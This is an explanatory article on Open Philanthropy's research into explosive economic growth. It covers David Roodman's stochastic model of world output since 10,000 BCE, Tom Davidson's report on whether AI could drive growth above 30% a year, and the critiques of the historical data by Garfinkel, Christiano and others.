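# Open Philanthropy's Research on Explosive Economic Growth and Its Role in Thinking About AI Risk

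## Why a grantmaker studied economic growth

In 2020 and 2021 Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, published two staff reports on the long-run growth of the world economy. In the first, David Roodman fitted a mathematical model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the second, Tom Davidson asked whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about explosive growth, by which he meant gross world product (GWP) rising by more than 30% a year. GWP is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year, and it has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. AI forecasters have since built on both reports, and economists have disputed them.

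### A funder choosing between causes

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025, it announced that its new name was Coefficient Giving and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff compare possible causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money others already spend on it) and tractability (how much further money would help). They have chosen causes including malaria, lead poisoning, factory farming and, since 2015, AI safety.

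The harm from malaria can be measured today, but the case for AI safety depended on a forecast of when someone would build a technology that did not yet exist. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and later its chief executive, called that technology transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of it within 20 years at 10% or more. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that if the chance were negligible, AI would still be a focus area, but the organization would not rank it so highly that year.

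Outsiders could not easily inspect the evidence behind the figure, because much of it came from conversations that Karnofsky had not documented. Three years later Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, conceded that the view was "very contentious". By then the organization was setting up "worldview investigations". Karnofsky (2020), in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, explained that staff would identify debatable beliefs that drove the choice between causes, examine the arguments on each side and write them up so that outsiders could criticize them. The organization had more than $200 million a year in grants to divide, so an error in such a belief could be expensive. The team soon dropped its other questions to study whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades, and hired Davidson to help. Karnofsky admitted that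 the work was harder than expected, because each question spanned several fields and the analyst would never be truly expert in any of them.

### What 3% growth would rule out

This work included a draft forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, that gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth in gross world product (GWP) to around 20–30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, called Cotra's probabilities very high for an "extraordinary claim" and looked for strong reasons to dismiss them. Economic evidence alone could provide such a reason. If it gave strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, it would also give strong grounds to doubt that transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, would arrive this century.

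In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) began with the view that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because demographers expect population growth to slow or halt by 2100 and economic growth should also slow as more countries approach the technological frontier. He called this a reasonable "inside view", a forecast from the particulars of the case, and set out to test it against an "outside view", a forecast from how often growth has changed in the past.

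However, the refutation would apply only to Cotra's definition. Karnofsky's 2016 definition didn't specify a growth rate, and it also covered surveillance systems or autonomous weapons that drove a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. A world with such systems could in principle keep growing at 3%.

### The two reports and their reviewers

On 15 June 2020, the date of his paper, Roodman also explained the work to general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He wrote that Open Philanthropy was interested because a funder might learn something about the shape of the future from the mathematical shape of the past. He had several concerns in mind, including AI, environmental collapse and the general instability of growth. Accordingly, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed the paper separately from three public reports on transformative AI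 and wrote that it "may help inform future funding priorities".

A year later, Davidson took up Roodman's model and linked the subject directly to AI. His plain-language summary appeared on 17 June 2021, and the full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), is dated 25 June. He credits Karnofsky with prompting the investigation and Cotra with extensive guidance.

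Roodman and Davidson both worked for a funder that had already made AI risk a priority, which made outside criticism more important. The outside economists Ben Jones, Chad Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl commented on Davidson's report, according to its acknowledgements. Two other outside economists, Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec, reviewed drafts in depth, as did Roodman.

### Growth rates and doubling times

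An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles its output in about 23 years. At 30% a year, doubling takes about 2.6 years. Davidson illustrates the difference with electrification, which took from 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

Both of these are cases of exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays fixed and every doubling takes equally long. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises. An economy might take 100 years for its first doubling, 50 for its second, and 25 for its third, with every doubling taking half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 200 years even if there are infinitely many of them, so output passes every finite level before year 200. Growth that follows a power law of this kind and would reach infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic. No real economy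 can reach infinite output, so anyone who fits such a curve to history has to explain where it stops applying.

### Why some model economies speed up

Economists describe how an economy makes things with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common textbook form is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is technology, in the sense of know-how. Set each input to 1 and output is 1. A second unit of capital, with the same workers and the same know-how, lifts output to 1.26. A third lifts it to 1.44 and a fourth to 1.59, so each unit adds less than the last. These are diminishing returns to capital. Davidson's example is laptops: the first billion make many people more productive, but once there are ten billion another billion hardly helps, because there is nobody left to use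 them.

Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, because a second set of factories and workers can produce as much as the first. The new factories need no new ideas, since any number of factories can use the same design at once. Economists call this property non-rivalry, and Davidson takes the insight from the economist Paul Romer's 1990 work. If technology also doubles, there are twice as many factories and each makes twice as much, so output quadruples. Doubling every input therefore more than doubles output, a property called increasing returns to scale.

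How the economy develops depends on which inputs grow when output grows. Capital grows with output because people invest part of what they produce in new machines. Growth economists call such an input accumulable. In the table below, every input starts at 1, and each accumulable input increases every generation by an amount equal to output at the start of that generation. Nothing wears out, and the other inputs stay at 1.

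| Accumulable inputs | Output at start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.68 | Growth slows |
| Capital and labour | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Exponential |
| Capital, labour and technology | 1 | 4 | 36 | 1,764 | Super-exponential |

Roodman uses the sequence 1, 4, 36 to show how technology can accelerate growth. In the first generation, every input doubles and output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. The example optimistically assumes that a unit of investment always yields the same amount of new know-how. If ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates less, and if the difficulty rises steeply enough, growth does not accelerate at all.

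### Three ways to model technology

Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, which students still learn, avoids explosive growth by leaving labour and technology out of the feedback loop. Both are exogenous, meaning that the modeller sets their growth rates. Capital alone cannot sustain growth because it has diminishing returns, so in the long run output per person grows only as fast as technology does. Assuming steady technical progress therefore produces steady growth, and Roodman says that Solow in effect built constant growth into his model.

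Davidson looked at papers that project gross world product to 2100. All of them treated labour as exogenous, often using United Nations projections, and most treated technology as exogenous too, typically with a constant rate of advance. A projection that assumes technology will keep advancing at about its present rate is hardly independent evidence that growth will do the same, which weakens the economic case against transformative AI.

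Endogenous growth models bring technology inside, so that researchers or research spending produce it. With L now standing for the number of researchers, a simple version is

growth rate of A = c × L × A^(φ − 1)

where c is a constant and φ (phi) measures how far existing ideas help people to find new ones. Hold the number of researchers fixed. If φ is greater than 1, growth speeds up as ideas pile up, and if φ is less than 1, growth fades. Only at exactly 1 does it stay constant, and there is no particular reason why φ should take that value. Growth theorists call this a knife-edge condition, and Davidson reports that they have struggled for decades to find a model of steady growth without one. He describes an exception, a model by Peretto from 2020 in which new firms keep appearing and dilute research spending at just the rate that holds growth constant. But it also implies that the number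 of firms grows faster than the population, which Davidson finds hard to square with how concentrated many markets are.

In semi-endogenous models, which go back to work by Chad Jones in 1995, φ is below 1. Ideas get harder to find, and growth stays steady only because the number of researchers keeps rising. If φ is −1, for instance, each doubling of technology quadruples the number of researchers needed to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. The number of researchers must then grow by about 4% a year to sustain 2% growth in technology. If it grows by only 2% a year, technology growth gradually falls to 1%. Davidson assigned a probability of about 75% to models of this family explaining recent growth, because research effort rose exponentially over the twentieth century while income per person grew at a constant rate.

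Under that theory too, 3% annual growth until 2100 is an unlikely default. The United Nations expects population growth to slow markedly this century, which would slow growth in the number of researchers, and living standards would then rise more slowly than they do now. This conclusion assumes that people do the research, whereas Davidson's case for explosive growth starts from the possibility that AI systems could do it instead.

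### Two trends that point in different directions

Both reports try to reconcile two facts about the past. The first is that frontier income, meaning output per person in the richest economies, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Economists usually use the United States to measure it. One participant in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth in the magazine *Asterisk*, stresses that electricity, the chemical industry and the computer each remade the material world during that time, yet are hard to find on a chart of American growth. If the trend continues, frontier income in 2100 will be nearly five times what it was in 2021. World output would grow a little faster than 2% a year, because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up.

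World output has grown at an accelerating rate over 10,000 years. Roodman's series, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 each. Davidson notes that annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The time output took to double therefore fell from about 2,300 years to 230 and then to 23. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades.

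The two series measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. World output is population multiplied by average income, and until about 1800, when most people lived barely above subsistence, it grew mostly because population did. Frontier income leaves out both population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries. But population explains only part of the acceleration, because output per person in England, France and the United States also grew faster over the centuries before its growth rate steadied. The evidence also varies in quality, since the recent figures come from national accounts and the ancient ones are informed guesses.

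Davidson gives the steady trend more weight for the near future because its data are newer and better. He gives the accelerating trend more weight the further ahead he looks, because it draws on a longer record. Based on these two trends alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. He calls this the "ignorance story", the position of someone who knows that growth has sped up greatly in the past but not why.

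## Roodman's model of 12,000 years of output

Roodman fitted an equation to the accelerating trend in world output a year before Davidson weighed that trend informally. He wanted to know how strongly growth has depended on the size of the economy, and what would follow if the same relationship held after 2019. In his equation, growth depends only on the level of world output and chance, a simplification he calls a radical caricature of human history.

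### The data

Roodman multiplied population estimates by estimates of output per person. His population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most later ones from the economic historian Angus Maddison. The income series is also based mainly on Maddison's figures, including the subsistence figure for 10,000 BCE. The table covers selected dates and uses 1990 dollars. Its last column gives growth rates derived from Roodman's output figures.

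| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | World output (billions) | Average annual growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | – |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | $404 | $2.0 | 0.005% |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 0.07% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | 0.17% |
| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 | 0.19% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 0.5% |
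| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | 3.7% |

Many of the older figures are interpolations. Where Roodman had a population estimate from before 1500 but no income estimate, he assumed income had risen and fallen with population. As a result, his series shows average income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. To allow for the poor quality of ancient data, he borrowed error margins from a database built for climate modelling and gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of the newest. The margins range from ±100% in 10,000 BCE to ±1% in 2000.

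Roodman also collected figures back to 1 million BCE but preferred to begin in 10,000 BCE, because the earlier numbers are even more conjectural and language evolved only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He suggests that before then, a new technique such as a better handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants.

### A law that reaches infinity

The simplest law of accelerating growth is

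dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

where Y is output, dY/dt is the amount by which it rises per year, and a and B are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate:

g = aY^B

If B is zero, the economy grows exponentially at the constant rate a. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. Roodman calls B the scale effect.

A positive B makes growth hyperbolic, and a short calculation gives the date at which output would become infinite. The quantity Y^(−B) shrinks as output grows. Its rate of change is −BY^(−B−1) × dY/dt, and substituting the law for dY/dt leaves −aB, a constant. The quantity therefore falls in a straight line, and output is infinite when it hits zero. The wait is its present value divided by the speed at which it falls, Y^(−B)/(aB). Since aY^B is the growth rate, this simplifies to

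time left = 1/(Bg)

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied this law to world population in *Doomsday*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates from the start of the Common Era to 1958 and found a B of about 1. At that value, population doubles whenever the time left before it reaches infinity halves. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, and Roodman takes the choice of date as a sign they were joking. Science News (1960) headlined its story *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*.

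The forecast was accurate for a generation. It gave 2.7 billion people for 1960, when 67 years were left, so it implied about 5.4 billion for 1993, 10.8 billion for 2010 and 21.6 billion for 2018. The world had 5.5 billion people in 1993, slightly more than forecast, but only 6.9 billion in 2010 and 7.5 billion in 2018. Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fallen by half. In early October 2026, five weeks before the forecast's end date, it has clearly failed. The formula fitted almost two thousand years of data but went wrong within decades of publication, which is a reason to be cautious about similar extrapolations. However, growth in world output has slowed less than population growth, so the same law might still describe output.

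Two later economists influenced Roodman most directly. In 1993 Michael Kremer gave the law an economic explanation: more people produce more ideas, and better technology lets the world feed more people. He fitted the law to a million years of population estimates and, using data up to 1960, put B at 1.22. In 2000 Robin Hanson modelled two million years of output, rather than population, as a sum of exponential processes, each of which took over from a slower one. He suggested that in the next phase the economy would double in a matter of days.

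### When growth would pass 30%

Roodman's preferred estimate of B for world output is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47%, because 2^0.552 is about 1.47. A 65-fold rise in output, approximately, takes growth from 3% to 30% a year.

At 3% growth, the formula gives 1/(0.552 × 0.03), or about 60 years, until output becomes infinite. At 30% growth, it gives about six years. An economy that grew by 3% in 2019 and followed the law exactly would therefore pass 30% growth around 2073 and reach infinite output around 2079.

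Roodman's fitted model gives much earlier dates because its growth rate depends only on the level of output, not on how fast the economy has recently grown. His estimate of a is 0.000147 when output is in billions of dollars. For the 2019 output of $73,640 billion, the law implies a growth rate of 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552, or about 7% a year, whereas output grew by about 3% that year. Starting from 7%, the formula has output reaching infinity in about 25 years, in the mid-2040s.

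### Why Roodman added randomness

The smooth law does not account for shocks such as the fall of Rome, the Black Death or the world wars. In a system with feedback, such shocks have lasting effects because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. Roodman also hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

He also needed, for statistical reasons, a model in which tiny random steps add up to the right distribution over any length of time. Kremer had assumed that growth between any two dates follows the smooth law plus an independent random error. If this rule holds for five-year periods, it doesn't hold for ten-year periods, because a shock in the first five years changes the starting point for the next five. The method is therefore inconsistent when the gaps between observations differ, and Roodman's gaps range from nine years to 5,000.

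Financial economists use such models, called stochastic differential equations, to price options. Roodman adapted one to world output:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The term sY^(1+B) is the deterministic law with s in place of a, and it represents the output that people reinvest in the sources of future output. The term δY adds growth or decay at a fixed percentage rate, so a negative δ represents depreciation. The random step dW has a mean of zero and a variance equal to the length of the time interval, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

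Roodman chose the square-root expression for convenience. With it, Y^(−B) follows a process that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951, so an exact formula gives the probability of every level of output at a later date. But B then determines both how growth accelerates and how shocks scale with output. At the fitted values, a typical random change over a year is about 0.5% of output at the level of 10,000 BCE and about 10% at the level of 2019. Shocks of 10% would make years of falling world output common, but in Roodman's data output fell only once between 1950 and 2019, by 0.7% in 2009. He acknowledges that this rigid form may lead the model to misjudge how random economic history has been.

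Roodman estimated s, B, δ and σ by maximum likelihood. For any set of values, the exact formula gives the probability of each observed output given the one before it, and he chose the values that make the whole series most probable. As a check, he simulated histories in which B was 0.552 and tried to recover it from data as sparse as the real series. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for Kremer's method. The simulations show that the technique works if the equation is correct, but they don't test that assumption.

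### A median explosion in 2047

When Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 2019 output, the median year of explosion, meaning infinite output, was 2047. The 95% confidence range of ±16 years reflects uncertainty in the median itself, so individual simulated futures vary more widely. Davidson reports that the model's median for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

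Even with randomness included, output in Roodman's model almost certainly becomes infinite. Starting from 2019, the modelled chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. The chance is so small because the fitted depreciation rate is close to zero. World output would have to fall below about $69 million a year, less than a twentieth of its level in 10,000 BCE, before depreciation outweighed reinvestment. The 1 in 10^69 figure is valid only if the model's equation is correct.

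Shocks greatly affect when output explodes. Roodman also simulated histories that began in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion. In one of the 20 he plotted, output explodes by 3000 BCE, as might have happened if someone had invented the wheel a thousand years sooner. In others, it has still not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion year from that starting point is 1527 CE.

The forecast depends noticeably on which data enter the fit. Roodman tried four versions:

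| Data | Estimate of B | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, starting from the first observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.518 | 2060 | 98% |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.630 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.429 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.552 | 2047 | About 1 in 6 billion |

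Using yearly data moves the median explosion year from 2047 to 2073. Roodman argues that short-term swings around a trend in the yearly figures, such as recessions followed by recoveries, would bias the estimate of B downward. His argument is reasonable, but he describes his preference for the last row as mild. Quoting 2047 without the other rows makes the result look more exact than it is.

The first row implies that, if the model is right about the past million years, civilization had about a 2% chance of ever taking off. Roodman gives two possible explanations. One is that our ancestors were lucky, and only people in a lucky history are around to do the calculation. The other is that the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

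By contrast, errors in the ancient figures make little difference to the date. With data to 2019, Roodman's median explosion year was 2047. Raising the oldest output estimates almost threefold, with smaller increases for later dates, moved it to 2043, and dividing by the same factors moved it to 2050. He also tried a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated ancient incomes by another method. That series stops in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there for comparison. His shortened series gave a median of 2031, well before 2047, and De Long's gave 2022, which has already passed without an explosion.

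Roodman compared his equation with one that leaves out the accelerating term sY^(1+B), and he firmly rejected the simpler version based on the data. Constant exponential growth is therefore a poor description of the whole 12,000 years, but this result doesn't settle whether it describes the past century well.

He also fitted the model to population alone, which gave a median explosion year of 2175. Fitting it to output per person gave 2028 for the world and 2065 for France, his stand-in for the richest economies. He considers the equation less suitable for these series because population depends on economic conditions that a one-variable model omits, and because people invest total output rather than output per person.

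### How the model handled past surprises

In simulations of Roodman's fitted model that start in 10,000 BCE, the real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This close match is partly circular, because Roodman used the same series to choose the model's parameters.

Roodman therefore ran a stricter test. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He then repeated the test for later dates, each time fitting the model to all the earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, even though the fit now included the fast growth of the preceding decades. In 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019, output was surprisingly low compared with the simulations.

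If the model were correct, these percentiles would scatter evenly between 0 and 100, and a high value would be no more likely to follow a high value than a low one. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. A formal test of the preferred fit in his technical paper supports this conclusion by rejecting the assumption that successive errors are independent (p = 0.007).

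These runs of errors weaken the forecast more than a few isolated misses would. The model predicts future growth only from the current level of output, so a long slowdown has no tendency to continue. The simulations from 2019 therefore begin with growth of about 7%, despite the decades of slow growth before then.

### The model with several inputs

A curve that fits the past may have no economic logic behind it. To answer that worry, Roodman built a second model from the standard production function, with technology (A), capital (K), population (P), human capital (H, meaning skills and education) and natural resources (R):

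Y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3 × R^0.1

Resources are fixed at 1 in the basic version. People reinvest part of output in each of the other inputs: 25% in capital, 20% in sustaining the population, 4% in education and 2.5% in research. Every input except resources also depreciates. The equation for technology is

dA/dt = 0.025 × A^φ × Y − 0.001 × A

where φ has the same role as in the endogenous growth models described earlier, except that research spending replaces the number of researchers. Roodman set it to −0.5 for illustration, so each advance makes the next one more expensive.

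The earlier 1, 4, 36 example is a simplified version of this economy. Roodman simulated the full version in steps of about ten minutes, starting with plenty of people and very little of the other inputs. Population fell at first because the economy couldn't support everyone. After about 500 years the system settled into near-stasis, and much later it exploded. The outcome was very sensitive to the starting point. The economy exploded when the other inputs started at 0.03117, but when they started 0.3% lower, at 0.03107, it stayed in a poverty trap and decayed.

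This instability persists even if ideas get harder to find, unless they do so very quickly. With Roodman's other parameter values, constant output is unstable for any φ above −9, and he calculates from American data for 1930–2015 that φ is about −3. As the economy approaches explosion, all the inputs accelerate together and output comes closer to following the one-variable law, which is his economic justification for fitting the simpler equation to history. Working backward from B = 0.552, he gets a φ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. A value of zero would mean that a given amount of research spending always buys the same absolute improvement in technology, so he sees no clear long-run trend toward ideas getting harder to find, even if they have in recent decades.

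The weakest part of this justification is population. In the model, higher output leads to more people, who help produce still more output. But the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, while output rose enormously. Roodman includes a term that reduces investment in population as technology improves, but he describes its size as arbitrary. The simulation therefore shows that conventional economic assumptions can produce an explosion, but not that today's economy satisfies them.

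### When explosion turns into collapse

In the basic version, finite natural resources slow growth without preventing an explosion. Roodman then changed the model so that resources grow by 0.1% a year, as sunlight replenishes the biosphere, but each unit of output uses up 0.01 units of them. He uses "resources" to mean underlying natural wealth, such as safe water supplies or the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases.

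For a long time the economy is too small to deplete resources much, and their slow increase brings the take-off forward by about 1,000 years. Once output starts to soar, the economy consumes resources much faster than they can recover. The stock of resources plunges, and because production depends on it, output falls to zero.

Roodman hopes that the scenario is unrealistic, and he has some grounds for that. The model fixes the amount of harm per unit of output, so the people in it can't respond to scarcity by switching to cleaner energy or spending part of their growing wealth on repairing the damage. Still, the simulation shows that a model can reproduce a long acceleration and end in collapse instead of infinity. This counters the common objection that accelerating-growth models must be wrong because they predict the impossible, since an infinite forecast from one simplified version is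 not enough to reject them all.

### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman's model projects infinite output in 2047. Following the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, he interprets this infinity as a sign that the model has left the range where it works and that some change of regime lies ahead, not as a literal forecast. Some factor the model could safely ignore at low growth rates must become important at high ones.

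One candidate is the delay in making and adopting innovations. In the equations, people do both instantly, in infinitely many tiny steps. That may be close enough to the truth when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. Realistic delays would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. The other candidates are physical limits on energy and resources, and shifts in what people consume and invest when their circumstances change radically.

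Roodman did not try to work out which of these would matter first. He thinks that if the long-run pattern continues, some kind of economic explosion will happen again, most plausibly through AI. But he also concludes from the infinities that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, so he does not expect steady growth. World output might spike, plunge or follow some complicated path in between.

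## Whether history shows a smooth acceleration

Roodman's forecast assumes that one relationship between output and growth has held for 12,000 years. Growth rose a great deal over that time, but it may have risen gradually over millennia, or stayed low until a few centuries ago and then jumped once. Roodman's rejection of constant growth doesn't show which happened, because growth was not constant in either case.

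### Gradual growth, a single jump or a series of modes

Economists who see a gradual rise explain it with Kremer's feedback between population and ideas. On this view, the industrial revolution continued a very old trend. A graph in Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a widely read blog post, plots how long world output took to double at each date. For most of history, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in the early twenty-first century.

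The rival reading is that the industrial revolution changed how growth works. Some barrier was removed, or a new feedback loop began, and the economy moved from slow growth to fast growth. If so, growth in earlier millennia is weak evidence about whether growth will speed up again.

Hanson (2000) offers a third reading, in which history is a series of exponential growth modes. Roodman explains that all the modes exist from the start, but the faster ones begin so small that they take a long time to noticeably affect total output. Suppose farming produces 100 units and grows by 0.1% a year, while industry produces 0.001 units and grows by 3%. Industry needs about 320 years to reach a tenth of total output, and only 150 more to reach nine-tenths. In those 150 years, total growth rises from 0.4% to 2.7% a year, although neither sector's growth rate has changed. A switch between modes can therefore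 look like gradual acceleration.

Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials fits his series with an average error below 2%, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. But the model has eight adjustable numbers, a starting size and a growth rate for each exponential, so the close fit is weaker evidence for it than it would be with fewer.

### The figures before 1500

Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). The hypothesis holds that from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Garfinkel spent much of this hobby project on the quality of the ancient data, and found "very little empirical support" for the hypothesis. Growth clearly rose in the centuries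 around the industrial revolution, but he saw almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He concluded that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well, and that we know little about growth before modern times.

Much of the ancient data is guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. In Roodman's data, population grows by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If 252 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 168 million, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who defended gradual acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post, thought the estimate for that date could quite plausibly be off by a factor of two or more.

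Even without such an error, most of the acceleration before 1500 depends on slow growth in one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. In Roodman's figures, population rises only from 4 million to 5 million in that time. It then grows by 0.07% a year until 1 CE, slightly faster than in the next 1,500 years.

Garfinkel also ran a regression on population data up to 1700, using an equation like Roodman's in which the growth rate depends on population raised to a power b. In his exchange with Christiano, he gave a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The range excludes one, the value in his hypothesis. It includes zero, which would mean steady growth, and 0.5, at which the growth rate doubles whenever population quadruples.

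Roodman's main objection was that growth accelerates at any b above zero, so rejecting a value of one doesn't rule out acceleration. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. The early figures therefore don't establish either acceleration or steady growth, which is a narrower result than his summary may suggest.

Adding the modern data does little to show whether growth accelerated smoothly. A world with no growth until 1700 and 2% a year afterwards would also produce a positive b, so Garfinkel thought Kremer's regression showed only that growth had risen. Roodman thought this went too far, because Kremer had also checked whether his model's errors were independent of one another, and a badly wrong model would tend to fail that check. However, Roodman's own preferred fit failed a similar check.

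Archaeology offers some evidence that doesn't rest on guesses about world population. Researchers such as Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimate prehistoric growth from radiocarbon dates, taking more dated remains from a period as a sign of more people. Garfinkel found that such series often show a burst of growth in one region, which the researchers tend to attribute to the start of intensive farming there. Roodman called this his favourite part of the analysis and said that growth may come in episodes. Christiano distrusted the method, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data can't help to choose between the two readings.

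Davidson reports that his own sensitivity analysis found accelerating growth before the industrial revolution. He lists the disagreement with Garfinkel as unresolved and suggests that the length of the series, or the choice between population and output, might explain it. He also fitted Roodman's model to shortened output series. The model still put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% when the data began in 1300 or earlier, but not when they began in 1600. All these series run to the present and so include the industrial revolution. They show that the forecast doesn't depend on the oldest figures, but not whether growth was accelerating before 1500. Davidson concedes that true growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. He writes that this would weaken the evidence for the feedback but hardly change the model's predictions.

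### What happened around the industrial revolution

Because the early figures were so poor, Garfinkel relied on other kinds of evidence to explain why he leaned toward a single transition. Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions, while China, with roughly 30 times as many people, made negligible technical progress in the same period. If population drives ideas, it is surprising that the take-off started in Britain.

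The economic historian Robert Allen has an explanation that doesn't depend on population. As Garfinkel summarizes it, expanding trade had made English wages unusually high, and England had cheap coal, so labour-saving machines paid for themselves there first. Fossil fuels also removed a limit on growth. Before them, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and societies struggled to raise the amount each person could use.

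Defenders of the feedback can reply that ideas spread between connected countries, so the theory doesn't imply that the most populous country will industrialize first. They can also argue that world growth was already rising between 1500 and 1800, before coal mattered much, so the "jump" must have lasted several centuries. Garfinkel answers that maize and potatoes from the Americas raised Old World populations after 1500, a stroke of luck that no growth model would predict.

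Anton Howes, a historian of the industrial revolution, added in the comments that the gains from any single invention run out. The tractor helps the first few hundred farms enormously and later ones less, until every farm has one. Total output seems to grow exponentially when such gains come close together, and to stagnate when they are far apart. A brilliant improvement to manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Aggregate figures may therefore hide both sudden and gradual changes.

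Karnofsky, in the Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth*, called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the period since 1500, but it is generous for earlier millennia, where one doubtful population figure can remove the trend.

A single jump would be a weaker basis for forecasting explosive growth, but it wouldn't rule out another. Davidson points out that anyone who wants to rule one out has to explain why the growth rate could leap in the past but cannot again. Hanson's modes lead to an even more extreme forecast than Roodman's curve. Roodman notes that if the next mode doubles output in days, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. That extrapolation rests on very few transitions. It also relies on comparing ratios of growth rates, a method the economist Benjamin Jones objects to.

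### Kremer's five isolated regions

Kremer looked for evidence of the feedback that didn't depend on estimates of world growth. As Davidson describes it, he took five regions that had been cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and nearby Flinders Island. All began with hunter-gatherers, but their populations differed greatly. If more people produce more ideas, and ideas couldn't spread between regions, technology should have advanced faster in the regions with more people. By 1500 the regions ranked in the same order in technology as they had in population in 10,000 BCE.

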